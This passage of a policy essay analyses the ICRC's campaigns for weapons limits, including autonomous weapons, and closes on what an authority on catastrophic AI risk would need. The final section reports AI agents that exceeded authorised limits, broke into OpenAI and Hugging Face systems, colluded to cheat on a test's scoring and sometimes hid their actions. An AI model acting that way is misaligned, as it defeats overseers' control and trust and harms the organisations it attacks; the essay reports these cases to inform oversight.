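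This definition is broad enough to cover warship guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, which navies have had for decades. It does not cover a drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire.

### From expert meetings to a position

The ICRC held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014, the same year the parties to the CCW began discussing them. The experts considered technical, military, legal and humanitarian questions. A second meeting, in March 2016, focused on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. This let the ICRC leave aside weapons that only fly or navigate by themselves.

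The ICRC then published papers on ethics in 2018 and on the technical side of human control in 2019. In June 2020 it issued a report, written with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, on how to put human control into practice.

From 2015 the ICRC urged governments to agree on international limits on autonomous weapons. It recommended limits covering predictability, targets, duration, area and supervision. For several years it did not say whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice, a gap it acknowledged in a background paper.

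The ICRC called for legally binding rules on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021, when its president, Peter Maurer, presented the new position to governments in an online briefing. Tucker (2021) reported in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* that experts expected the call to reshape the international debate because of the ICRC's standing with governments.

Seven years had passed since the first expert meeting, less time than the ICRC had waited to act on landmines. Its model was the ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted before armies used the weapons widely.

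### What the ICRC would ban and what it would restrict

The ICRC recommended that governments adopt new binding rules with three parts:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects;
- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people;
- restrictions on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons.

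For the weapons that would remain lawful, the ICRC proposed a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature;
- limits on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- limits on the situations in which armies use it, such as only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
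- requirements for effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

Tanks, warships, missiles and military radars are military by nature. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location, and can stop being targets. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. If an army programs a weapon to attack that bus, and the weapon finds it back on its usual route, the weapon will kill civilians.

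The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the aim as preventing the use of "the most unacceptable ones", so the ICRC is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. A warship's missile defences would probably pass its tests, because they target missiles, they cover a small area around the ship for a short time, there are usually few civilians nearby, and the crew can turn them off.

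Campaigners have moved towards a similar position. In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it joined Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

### Arguing without wound records

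The ICRC's first argument is about foresight. IHL requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. An officer who orders an artillery strike on a building can at least find out who is inside. If he releases a weapon to search a valley for six hours, he must make those judgements in advance, for targets he has not seen. The longer the weapon searches and the larger the area, the more can change before it strikes.

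Software that learns from data can make the problem worse, because its designers may be unable to explain why it treated one object as a match and not another. The ICRC (2026) is especially concerned about AI that can respond differently to the same information. An army cannot test such a system once and assume it will behave the same way next time.

This argument is the least controversial part of the case because it starts from the existing rule against indiscriminate weapons. It applies more strongly to less predictable weapons. A simple system that targets radars over an empty sea is fairly predictable, so the ICRC would restrict it rather than ban it.

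The ICRC also argues that people must make the legal judgements, because the law binds people and a court cannot punish a machine. These judgements are hardest when the target is a person. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but may look much the same to a sensor as one who is still fighting. IHL forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and an army that uses a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may in effect be breaking that rule.

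In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It used the same cautious phrase about nuclear weapons in 1996. The ICRC wants a new rule against autonomous attacks on people because an army could construct a case in which existing law allows one, such as an attack on soldiers in a trench with no civilians for miles.

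The third argument is ethical. In its 2018 paper, the ICRC named three connected concerns: people would no longer make the decision to use force, nobody would clearly be responsible for it, and the victims would lose their human dignity. On this view, a machine only matches a pattern and doesn't decide, as a soldier does, that a particular person should die. The ICRC wrote in 2018 that these concerns could "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and by 2021 it said so without the "perhaps".

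The dignity argument is the weakest of the three. Artillery and mines also kill people whom nobody has individually chosen, and a dead soldier's family may not care how the decision was made. Dignity alone also makes it hard to justify the ICRC's distinction, which would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside but not attack the same men once they had climbed out. The 2020 report with the Stockholm institute acknowledged that attacks on occupied military vehicles, aircraft and buildings could also raise ethical concerns. The stronger reason for the distinction is that a sensor can recognise a tank more reliably than it can recognise surrender.

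The ICRC has less authority here than it had on mine injuries, because its staff are not obviously better judges of human dignity than anyone else. They do know what happens to wounded and captured soldiers, but this knowledge supports the argument about surrender more than the one about dignity.

### The objections

Russia has argued for years that a new treaty is unnecessary because international humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. Other states made the same argument in Geneva in November 2026, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting.

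The ICRC agrees that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. But it argued in the October 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* that without a specific agreement, governments can interpret the general rules differently. This is a good argument for a specific agreement, because two armies could review the same drone in private, reach opposite conclusions and never have to explain the difference.

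The objection that existing law is sufficient is stronger against the ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC itself describes as putting an existing rule into practice. The ban on targeting people would be new law, so a government that raises this objection is mainly rejecting that ban and the restrictions on targets.

Another objection is that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers because they do not panic, get tired or want revenge. The United States has argued in the CCW talks that automation can make attacks more accurate and so protect civilians.

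The ICRC (2026) replied that promoters often make such claims for new weapons, but that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This does not settle the question, because armies fought those wars with many kinds of weapons and the destruction may reflect what commanders chose to attack. A proper test would compare how often soldiers and machines hit the wrong target in similar conditions, but armies rarely publish such figures.

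A better reply is that the M85 bomblet failed far more often in Lebanon than in tests. The ICRC wants states to test autonomous weapons in "realistic and variable" environments. Its position also allows autonomous weapons for tasks where machines have the clearest advantage, such as intercepting a missile that arrives too fast for a person to react.

If machines became much better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a ban on using them to target people would be harder to defend. The ICRC would have to argue, as it has not yet had to, that protecting surrendering soldiers and preserving human dignity were worth the additional civilian deaths.

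Russia has also objected that governments do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. This was a serious problem in 2014. A definition can be too narrow, as when the word "primarily" nearly weakened the mine ban, or so broad that it covers weapons nobody wants to give up. The ICRC now considers the definition in the CCW group's text "workable and principled". Russia and the United States belong to the group that accepted that text, so disagreement over the definition is a weaker reason to delay than it was.

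### The 2026 deadline

In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, Maurer's successor at the ICRC, jointly asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes them as saying that clear limits would benefit all states. Guterres had been calling machines that can kill without human involvement unacceptable since at least March 2019, so the ICRC's 2021 position did not bring him to this view.

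The following month, the CCW's parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) until 2026 to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments that opposed a treaty take part, because the group could finish its work without agreeing that the result should be binding.

The Netherlands chaired the group and prepared a "rolling text", which it revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 more than 70 states took this view. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 members among them, just over half.

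On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in a text the ICRC published. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they defined as machines targeting people. In 2023 they had wanted governments to finish negotiating by 2026, but now they asked them to start. They called the CCW's review conference in November "the clearest path available".

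### The working paper on the GGE text

In the same month the ICRC sent the GGE its comments on the draft report. It wanted to keep:

- the definition of the weapons;
- the ban on using them where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires;
- the detailed measures for human judgement and control;
- the requirements for testing and reliability.

It also identified two gaps in the draft, which had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature. That limit was still in the text in December 2025. Its removal shows how a text can lose some of its strongest provisions in the search for consensus.

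The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps. It would prohibit weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the Ottawa treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Such a mine is a very simple weapon of this kind, since it attacks whoever steps on it, and most governments have already agreed to ban it.

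The ICRC gave other reasons for a ban on targeting people. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get them or modify weapons that armies had built for other targets. These are predictions, but mines and other small weapons have spread in the same way.

Despite the gaps, the ICRC urged governments to adopt the report and use it as a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It had made a similar choice on cluster munitions, accepting a weak article on joint operations to get a treaty. But the target restrictions are central to what it wants on autonomous weapons, so it was relying on later negotiations to restore them.

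The group met from 31 August to 4 September. On the last day, diplomats told Reuters that opposition from the United States and Russia made an agreement doubtful (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group's chair later told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had nevertheless adopted its report by consensus that day (UN, 2026).

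### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a text. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they show how many states support an idea. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists the votes. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes the second resolution, which led to talks in New York open to every state.

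The table's figures for December 2024 and December 2025 come from UN General Assembly records, and those for October 2026 come from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report collecting the views of states, the ICRC and others |
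| 2 December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Talks in New York |
| 1 December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Finishing the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 29 October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiating rules |

In 2023, 164 states supported the first resolution, which asked for a report. The support of 163 states for the 2026 resolution is more significant because that resolution asked for negotiations.

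The opponents changed from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia in 2023 to Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States in 2026. China abstained both times. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China's ambiguity was calculated, since China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

### The review conference in Geneva

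At the CCW conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»*. The ICRC and the campaigners wanted the same timetable. In early October the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument.

The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Excélsior had reported the week before that Russia was using procedural arguments to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. The dispute took up time that delegates needed to discuss the weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "very unfortunate" that they also failed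 to review how well states were complying with the CCW.

About 100 states supported binding rules. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, with Russia leading the opposition. According to Antena 3, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and bad faith, and contrasted it with the American delegates, who looked for a text that everyone could accept. The United States still refused to commit to a binding treaty. Kommersant listed all three among the states that considered the demands premature and excessive, but press reports give little detail about what Israel's delegates did.

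Antena 3 also named Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. But the same article said European and NATO states generally supported a protocol or were open to one, so some of these governments may have been willing to accept binding rules without pressing for them.

The talks ended shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Delegates agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years, but did not say whether it would be binding. A group of governmental experts will draft it and recommend its legal form, which could be a new protocol.

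Anews quoted Nakamitsu as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

Both descriptions are fair. The CCW had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing to produce any instrument, so this was progress. But the decision still requires consensus, so Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as it did in 2026, and so can any other party. The CCW's similarly loose mandate on cluster munitions in 2007 produced no protocol.

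The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It repeated its call for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and told states they "must find a way" to deliver what the 163 had asked for. "Find a way" leaves room for negotiations outside the CCW, like those on mines and cluster munitions. But the ICRC did not propose such negotiations, and a treaty made outside the CCW would probably leave out the countries that have invested most in these weapons.

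### AI that advises people

Armies also use AI to suggest targets to officers, who then decide whether to attack. Israel and the United States have used such systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3. The ICRC does not count these systems as autonomous weapons as long as a person chooses the target, so neither provision it proposed in August 2026 would apply to them.

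In a June 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the ICRC argued for a "human-centred approach". It holds that AI may help officers by sorting information faster than they could, but that people must still make the legal judgements and be able to question the AI's suggestions.

This is a weaker safeguard than a ban. An army could comply with the ICRC's proposed treaty by having an officer approve every target on a machine's list, even if he had only seconds to look at each one. The ICRC could then argue that he had broken the existing duty to do everything feasible to check a target before attacking it, but it would be relying on general rules that, as it said in 2023, governments can interpret differently.

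## Judging whether the ICRC's word made the difference

Governments banned anti-personnel mines about three and a half years after the ICRC asked them to, but its request may not have been the reason. Campaigners, deminers and several foreign ministries also wanted a ban. To measure the ICRC's influence, we would have to know what governments would have done without it. The next best approach is to check the rival explanations against the dates, the statements of the people involved, and the results for different weapons.

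### Four explanations

The ICRC's word may have made a difference because officials expected campaigners to condemn mines, while the ICRC had hospital records and a reputation for taking no side, which made its findings easier to cite to sceptical generals. Borrie found that some governments could justify the Oslo process on cluster munitions more easily once the ICRC supported it, which is fairly direct evidence of this.

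Kenneth Rutherford credits the campaigners in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (2000). Rutherford, an American political scientist, lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and co-founded a survivors' group in the campaign, so he was not a detached observer. He points out that there was little reaction abroad when Soviet forces used mines irresponsibly in Afghanistan in the 1980s, or when fighters laid huge numbers in Cambodia. Governments took up the subject only after campaigners demanded a ban in the early 1990s.

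On his account, the campaigners then turned mines from a military issue into a humanitarian one, on which generals no longer had the final say. Opponents of a ban rarely disputed the suffering, so they had to defend the weapon while expressing sympathy for its victims.

Richard Price makes a related argument in "Reversing the Gun Sights" (1998). In his view, campaigners forced governments to publicly justify a weapon they had never had to explain, and tied the proposed ban to rules that governments already accepted, such as the protection of civilians. On this account, the ICRC played an indirect role, because it had spent decades developing those rules.

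Public pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Rutherford cites a 1996 Gallup poll in which 83% of Russians and 82% of Indians wanted their countries to sign a ban, but neither government has signed.

Another explanation is that a few determined governments and a forum without a veto made the difference. The CCW's parties failed to ban mines in May 1996. Sixteen months later many of the same governments, with much the same evidence, adopted a ban in Oslo, where no state could block the text. Jody Williams, who coordinated the ICBL, credited small and middle powers working with civil society (Williams, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*). Mexico, which supported the ban, used its own veto in 1997 to stop the Conference on Disarmament from taking up landmines, which helped keep the negotiations in Axworthy's hands. But this explanation leaves open why Canada, Austria and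 Norway cared enough to take the lead.

The most sceptical explanation is that states gave up only weapons they could spare. Rutherford rejects it but gives figures that support it. By March 1999, 12 of 17 states in the Middle East and North Africa and 21 of 35 in the Asia-Pacific region had not signed the Ottawa treaty, compared with 2 of 35 in the Americas, where few governments feared invasion. He also concedes that most signatories gave up nothing they needed to defend themselves.

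His best reply is that eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of mines over the previous thirty years had signed, including Italy, France and Britain. They lost some trade, but mines are cheap, and lost sales don't threaten a country's security. The five withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence for the sceptics, because those governments left the ban when they felt threatened. But Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when both already bordered Russia, so the treaty had led them to accept some risk.

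### Who spoke first

The ICRC called for a mine ban in February 1994, after others had already done so. In January 1991 the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children asked the US Senate for a ban. Two other organisations, one American and one German, agreed that year to build a campaign, and six groups launched the ICBL in October 1992. The same year Congress stopped American exports of mines at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend the measure for three years.

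The ICRC had worked on mines for much longer, though. Its discussions in the 1970s led to the limited rules of 1980, and its surgeons published their main article on mine injuries in 1991. Rutherford counts the ICRC as a non-governmental organisation, and his account of what such organisations achieved includes the 1970s discussions and the ICRC's 1996 military study. Some of his evidence for the campaigners' influence is therefore also evidence for the ICRC's.

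Belgium became the first country to ban mines by law in March 1995, a year after the ICRC's call. The ICRC may have turned a campaigners' demand into something a cabinet could adopt, but the law may also have passed because campaigners had another year to press their case.

The order differs for other weapons. The ICRC's best claim to early leadership is on blinding lasers, where it was holding expert meetings by 1989, well before Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban in 1995. On cluster munitions, it called for a treaty less than two weeks before Norway announced its initiative, but Norway had already suspended its use of the weapons that year and could hardly have planned the initiative so quickly. On autonomous weapons, the ICRC followed Human Rights Watch by nearly nine years.

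Timing can show that the ICRC did not put a subject on the agenda, but not whether a later ICRC statement persuaded governments that were still undecided.

### What ministers and diplomats said

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy told the campaigners in Ottawa that they were "largely responsible for our being here today". He was thanking them in person and needed them to lobby other governments, so the compliment is only moderate evidence of their influence.

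South Africa's defence minister, Joe Modise, was more specific, telling Rutherford in May 1997 that General Norman Schwarzkopf's support for a ban had greatly influenced his government's decision. Schwarzkopf, who had led the Coalition in the Gulf War, and 14 other retired American commanders had signed an open letter to President Clinton in the *New York Times* in April 1996. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation paid for the letter. The ICRC had published its own military study a month before the letter, but Modise cited Schwarzkopf's support.

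His answer supports the ICRC's view that soldiers listen to soldiers, but it also shows that campaigners could find soldiers on their own. Many of South Africa's campaigners also had the advantage of having worked with the new ministers in the struggle against apartheid.

In Britain the pressure came partly through the Red Cross, though not the ICRC. Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola in January 1997 as a guest of the British Red Cross and the Halo Trust, a mine-clearance charity, and called for a ban. A government official called her a "loose cannon". Tony Blair's Labour Party had campaigned on a ban and took office that May, but its first announcement kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances. The government then dropped the exception. Rutherford credits the princess and the charities with holding Blair to his promise. The change of government probably mattered at least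 as much, and hospital statistics play no part in this account.

Formal texts are little help. Governments recognised the efforts of both the Movement and the ICBL in the preamble to the Ottawa treaty, but did not separate their effects.

The evidence that the ICRC influenced the wording is clearer. The four European governments quoted its phrase "inaccurate and unreliable" to argue for keeping some cluster munitions, and they would have had little reason to do so unless other delegations respected the ICRC.

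### Anti-vehicle mines

The ICRC has also spent years on efforts that produced much less, including its work on anti-vehicle mines. These mines hold several kilograms of explosive and usually need far more than a person's weight to set them off, but a bus or an ambulance can do so as well as a tank. A few of them on a road, or even a rumour of them, can cut off a district from food deliveries and hospitals.

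The Ottawa treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and the CCW's 1996 protocol regulates them only loosely. The protocol requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable with ordinary equipment, but it has no such rule for anti-vehicle mines. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy or neutralise themselves only "to the extent feasible".

From 2001, Denmark and the United States led a group of about 30 governments that wanted to close these gaps. They proposed requiring all anti-vehicle mines to be detectable and those outside fenced and marked areas to have a limited life. The ICRC supported stricter rules and gave the CCW's experts evidence of what the mines did to civilians and aid convoys. Russia, China and Pakistan were among the governments that resisted. An army that relies on mines to stop tanks has a reason to want mines the enemy cannot find, and replacing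 old stocks is expensive.

The talks ended without agreement at the November 2006 review conference. About 25 states, including the United States, declared that they would follow similar rules as national policy. Later attempts also failed. In December 2021 the ICRC regretted that the CCW's parties were "again unable to agree" on measures against a harm it called "long-standing and well documented" (ICRC 2021).

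The ICRC had the same standing on anti-vehicle mines as in the campaign against anti-personnel mines, and this time the United States supported new rules. But no government took the issue out of the CCW, as Canada and Norway had done with other weapons. Both countries had kept anti-vehicle mines. The Pentagon study that Blagden quoted in 1996 had found these mines far more useful than anti-personnel mines, so armies had more to lose. Campaigners had also put most of their effort into anti-personnel mines.

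### Explosive weapons in towns and cities

Bombs, artillery shells and rockets are the ordinary equipment of every army, so the ICRC has never asked governments to ban them. It objects to armies using the ones with wide-area effects in populated areas. A weapon can have such effects because its warhead is very large, it often misses, or its launcher fires many rockets at once. In a city, the explosions also break water mains and power lines, and people then die because hospitals have no electricity or the water is dirty.

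In 2009 the UN Secretary-General drew attention to the use of explosive weapons in populated areas, and in March 2011 campaign groups formed an international network on the issue. That October the ICRC said that armies should avoid using explosive weapons with a wide impact area in densely populated places, although no treaty expressly prohibited their use there. It later described this as a policy of avoidance, under which commanders should not use such weapons in those places unless they can sufficiently limit the area affected.

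This case is harder to make than the one against mines, because the same howitzer may be lawful against a trench and unlawful against an apartment block, so a lawyer has to judge each attack separately. A general rule would also have affected the weapons armies depend on most.

In late 2019, Ireland began consultations outside the CCW on a political declaration. Governments finished the text in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began bombarding its cities. The bombardment probably made the subject more urgent for European governments. More than 80 states, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the declaration in Dublin that November, but Russia and China did not.

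The states promised to adopt policies that help avoid harm to civilians, including "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when they expect such harm. The promise is not legally binding, and "as appropriate" leaves the decision to each army. The ICRC had wanted a stronger presumption against use. But three military powers that had argued over every earlier draft accepted this text, which commits them to review how their forces train and plan.

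### Seven weapons compared

The table summarises how each effort went. "Military concession" means how far armies accepted that they could do without the weapon, or at least without some uses of it.

| Weapon | Injury evidence | Legal finding | Military concession | Forum rule | Result | Major powers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Few victims; eye specialists' predictions | No agreed finding | High; hardly any army had them | Consensus | Ban on use and transfer, 1995 | US, Russia, China, Britain and France all joined |
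| Anti-personnel mines | Strong; hospital records and surveys | Disputed; ban does not rest on one | Partial; officers disagreed | No veto | Full ban, 1997 | Britain and France joined; US, Russia and China did not |
| Cluster munitions | Strong; accident records and field checks | ICRC saw serious problems; no court ruling | Partial; some users gave up stocks late | No veto | Ban with narrow exemption, 2008 | Britain and France joined; US, Russia and China did not |
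| Nuclear weapons | Strong, but only from 1945 | Generally unlawful; one case left open | None by states that own them | No veto | Ban for its parties, 2017 | All nuclear-armed states stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons | Little | Existing law applies; its meaning is disputed | Small | Consensus | Talks on an instrument of undecided status, 2026 | US and Russia opposed a binding text; China abstained at the UN |
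| Anti-vehicle mines | Moderate; road accidents and blocked aid | Lawful, with limits on use | Small | Consensus | General rules, 1996; nothing binding since | US wanted stricter rules; Russia and China resisted |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas | Strong | Lawful; some uses are indiscriminate | Partial; armies kept the weapons | Each state chose whether to endorse | Political declaration, 2022 | US, Britain and France endorsed; Russia and China did not |

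The ICRC argued for new limits in all seven cases, so its support was not enough on its own to produce a ban. The strength of the medical evidence did not decide the result either. Blinding lasers had almost no victims, and their ban is the only one that all the major powers accepted. Explosive weapons kill and injure far more civilians, but governments agreed only to a political promise.

The size of the military concession best fits the major powers' behaviour, since they gave up a weapon they hardly had and kept those they relied on. The forum's rules seem to explain whether the other states could make a treaty without them. The three bans that major powers stayed out of all came from forums without a veto, while the two efforts still in the CCW have produced no new binding rule.

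The comparison includes no weapon on which the ICRC was silent, so it cannot show whether the mine ban, for example, would have failed without the ICRC. Rutherford notes that the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons before Ottawa usually began with the major powers and gave campaigners no part in the negotiations. Powerful states that want limits can therefore agree on them without a humanitarian campaign, so the ICRC's help is more likely to matter when those states do not want limits.

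Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and identified several factors that helped them succeed: uncertainty among policymakers, a chance to present the issue in a new way, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. Uncertainty may explain why the ICRC's surgeons had more effect on mines than on nuclear weapons, since a trusted source has more influence on people who have not made up their minds. Few officials had thought much about mines before 1991, whereas the nuclear powers had been developing doctrine for decades.

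Autonomous weapons are the most recent test. The experts Tucker quoted in 2021 expected the ICRC's new position to reshape the debate. That December the ICRC told the CCW it was confident that governments would find a path to a binding instrument the following year, but they did not. In June 2026 the ICRC asked governments for a stronger draft, a UN vote reaffirming that negotiations were urgent, and the start of talks on a new protocol (ICRC 2026). It got the vote, but the draft lost one of the limits the ICRC wanted, and the talks it got may not lead to a protocol.

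### Issues that never reach the agenda

If the ICRC's approval helps an issue, an issue it stays silent on may suffer. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the American political scientist Charli Carpenter examined why some weapons attract campaigns while others that seem just as troubling do not. Carpenter compared landmines and blinding lasers, which governments had restricted, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which campaigners were then largely ignoring. Armies use depleted uranium, a dense metal, in anti-tank shells, and critics fear that its dust causes illness.

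She needed to include the two neglected weapons because studying only successful campaigns would have hidden the problem. She also considered how well connected each organisation was to the others in its field. She concluded that choices inside the best-connected organisations were an important influence on which weapons got attention, and that scholars should study those choices more closely than they study the activists who first raise an issue or the governments that respond. Smaller groups tend to follow these organisations, and donors and diplomats take the organisations' interest as a sign that a problem is serious.

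The ICRC is among the best-connected bodies working on weapons, so on this theory it has influence even when it does nothing. A government that dislikes a proposed ban can note that the ICRC has not asked for one.

Autonomous weapons soon provided a test of Carpenter's argument. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been raising the alarm since 2004, but other advocacy groups had "virtually ignored" its calls for a ban. That changed in 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject. A coalition launched its campaign the following April. The basic demand was the same, but a much better-known organisation was now making it. This supports Carpenter, although drones had also become more common, and the US Defense Department had issued its own policy on autonomy in weapons the same month as the report.

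It also suggests that the ICRC is not the only gatekeeper, and that activists it turns down can try other organisations. Human Rights Watch took up the issue of autonomous weapons before the ICRC held its first expert meeting on them. On landmines, the ICBL was winning over American senators before the ICRC endorsed a ban. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued in 2019 that well-connected, wealthy organisations often have less power to set or block an agenda than Carpenter and others had thought. She stressed the wider community of groups and individual campaigners, who compete for control of issues and for professional growth.

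Defenders of the ICRC's caution usually argue that it protects the ICRC's credibility. If the ICRC condemned every suspect weapon, governments would learn to discount its warnings, and one mistake could damage its authority on all the others. With depleted uranium, for example, an early call for a ban could have left the ICRC defending a medical claim that its own doctors could not support. UN scientists who examined sites in Kosovo after the 1999 war found only localised contamination and no significant health risk in most places.

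This defence works much better when evidence is uncertain than when harm is well documented, and it doesn't explain the ICRC's six-year wait over cluster munitions. Waiting has not reliably led to quicker results either. Governments adopted the cluster munitions treaty 18 months after the ICRC called for one, and the mine ban 43 months after its call. But more than five years after its call for new rules on autonomous weapons, they had not even agreed that the rules should be binding.

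Outsiders have trouble judging whether the ICRC chooses well, because it publishes no list of the weapons it has considered and decided to leave alone.

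## What an authority on catastrophic AI risk would have to do

The ICRC's record on weapons suggests six things that a similar authority on catastrophic AI risk would need.

| Requirement | What the ICRC did on weapons | The equivalent for catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| First-hand evidence | Kept records of the wounded in its own hospitals | Collect its own records of how AI systems fail or cause harm |
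| A measure officials accept | Compared the surgery and blood that different weapons required | Express the danger in terms that a government's own experts can check |
| A rule to judge by | Applied the two general weapons rules | Apply a standard that governments already accept |
| An answer to the strategic and economic case | Asked officers what mines had achieved in past wars | Find out what a country or company would lose by accepting a limit |
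| A seat where rules are written | Attended treaty talks and proposed wording | Take part in talks that could produce binding limits |
| Distance from every party | Took no side between armies | Depend on no developer, government or campaign |

The ICRC itself has not always met all six requirements. It has few injury records for autonomous weapons, and the nuclear powers have never accepted its reply to the argument for deterrence. A body that met only some of the requirements could still influence governments, but probably the ones with the least to give up.

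### First-hand evidence

AI systems have not caused mass casualties, so an authority could not begin with hospital records. However, in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including "documented deaths", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Doctors could investigate these deaths as surgeons investigated mine wounds, but the deaths reveal little about whether people could lose control of an AI system or use one to kill on a large scale.

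More relevant evidence comes from AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks exceeded their authorised limits and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, no human directed the individual steps.

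Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days on the premises of OpenAI, which held most of the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had cooperated to cheat on a test. About 1,200 agents took part, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

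The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but nearly all the data covered a single week in July. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation. The team also relied heavily on AI to read the material, and acknowledged that the AI had much worse judgement than human researchers.

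Hugging Face could check part of what happened because it had its own logs. Its analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the attack happened and fairly confident about what the agents were trying to do, but they know much less about why OpenAI's safeguards failed.

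METR had already published a broader study in May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and unpublished information. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes hiding what they had done. Like a hospital's count of mine patients, that figure covers only known cases and doesn't show how often such incidents happen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November alleges 80 incidents at that company alone, but no court has yet tested the figure.

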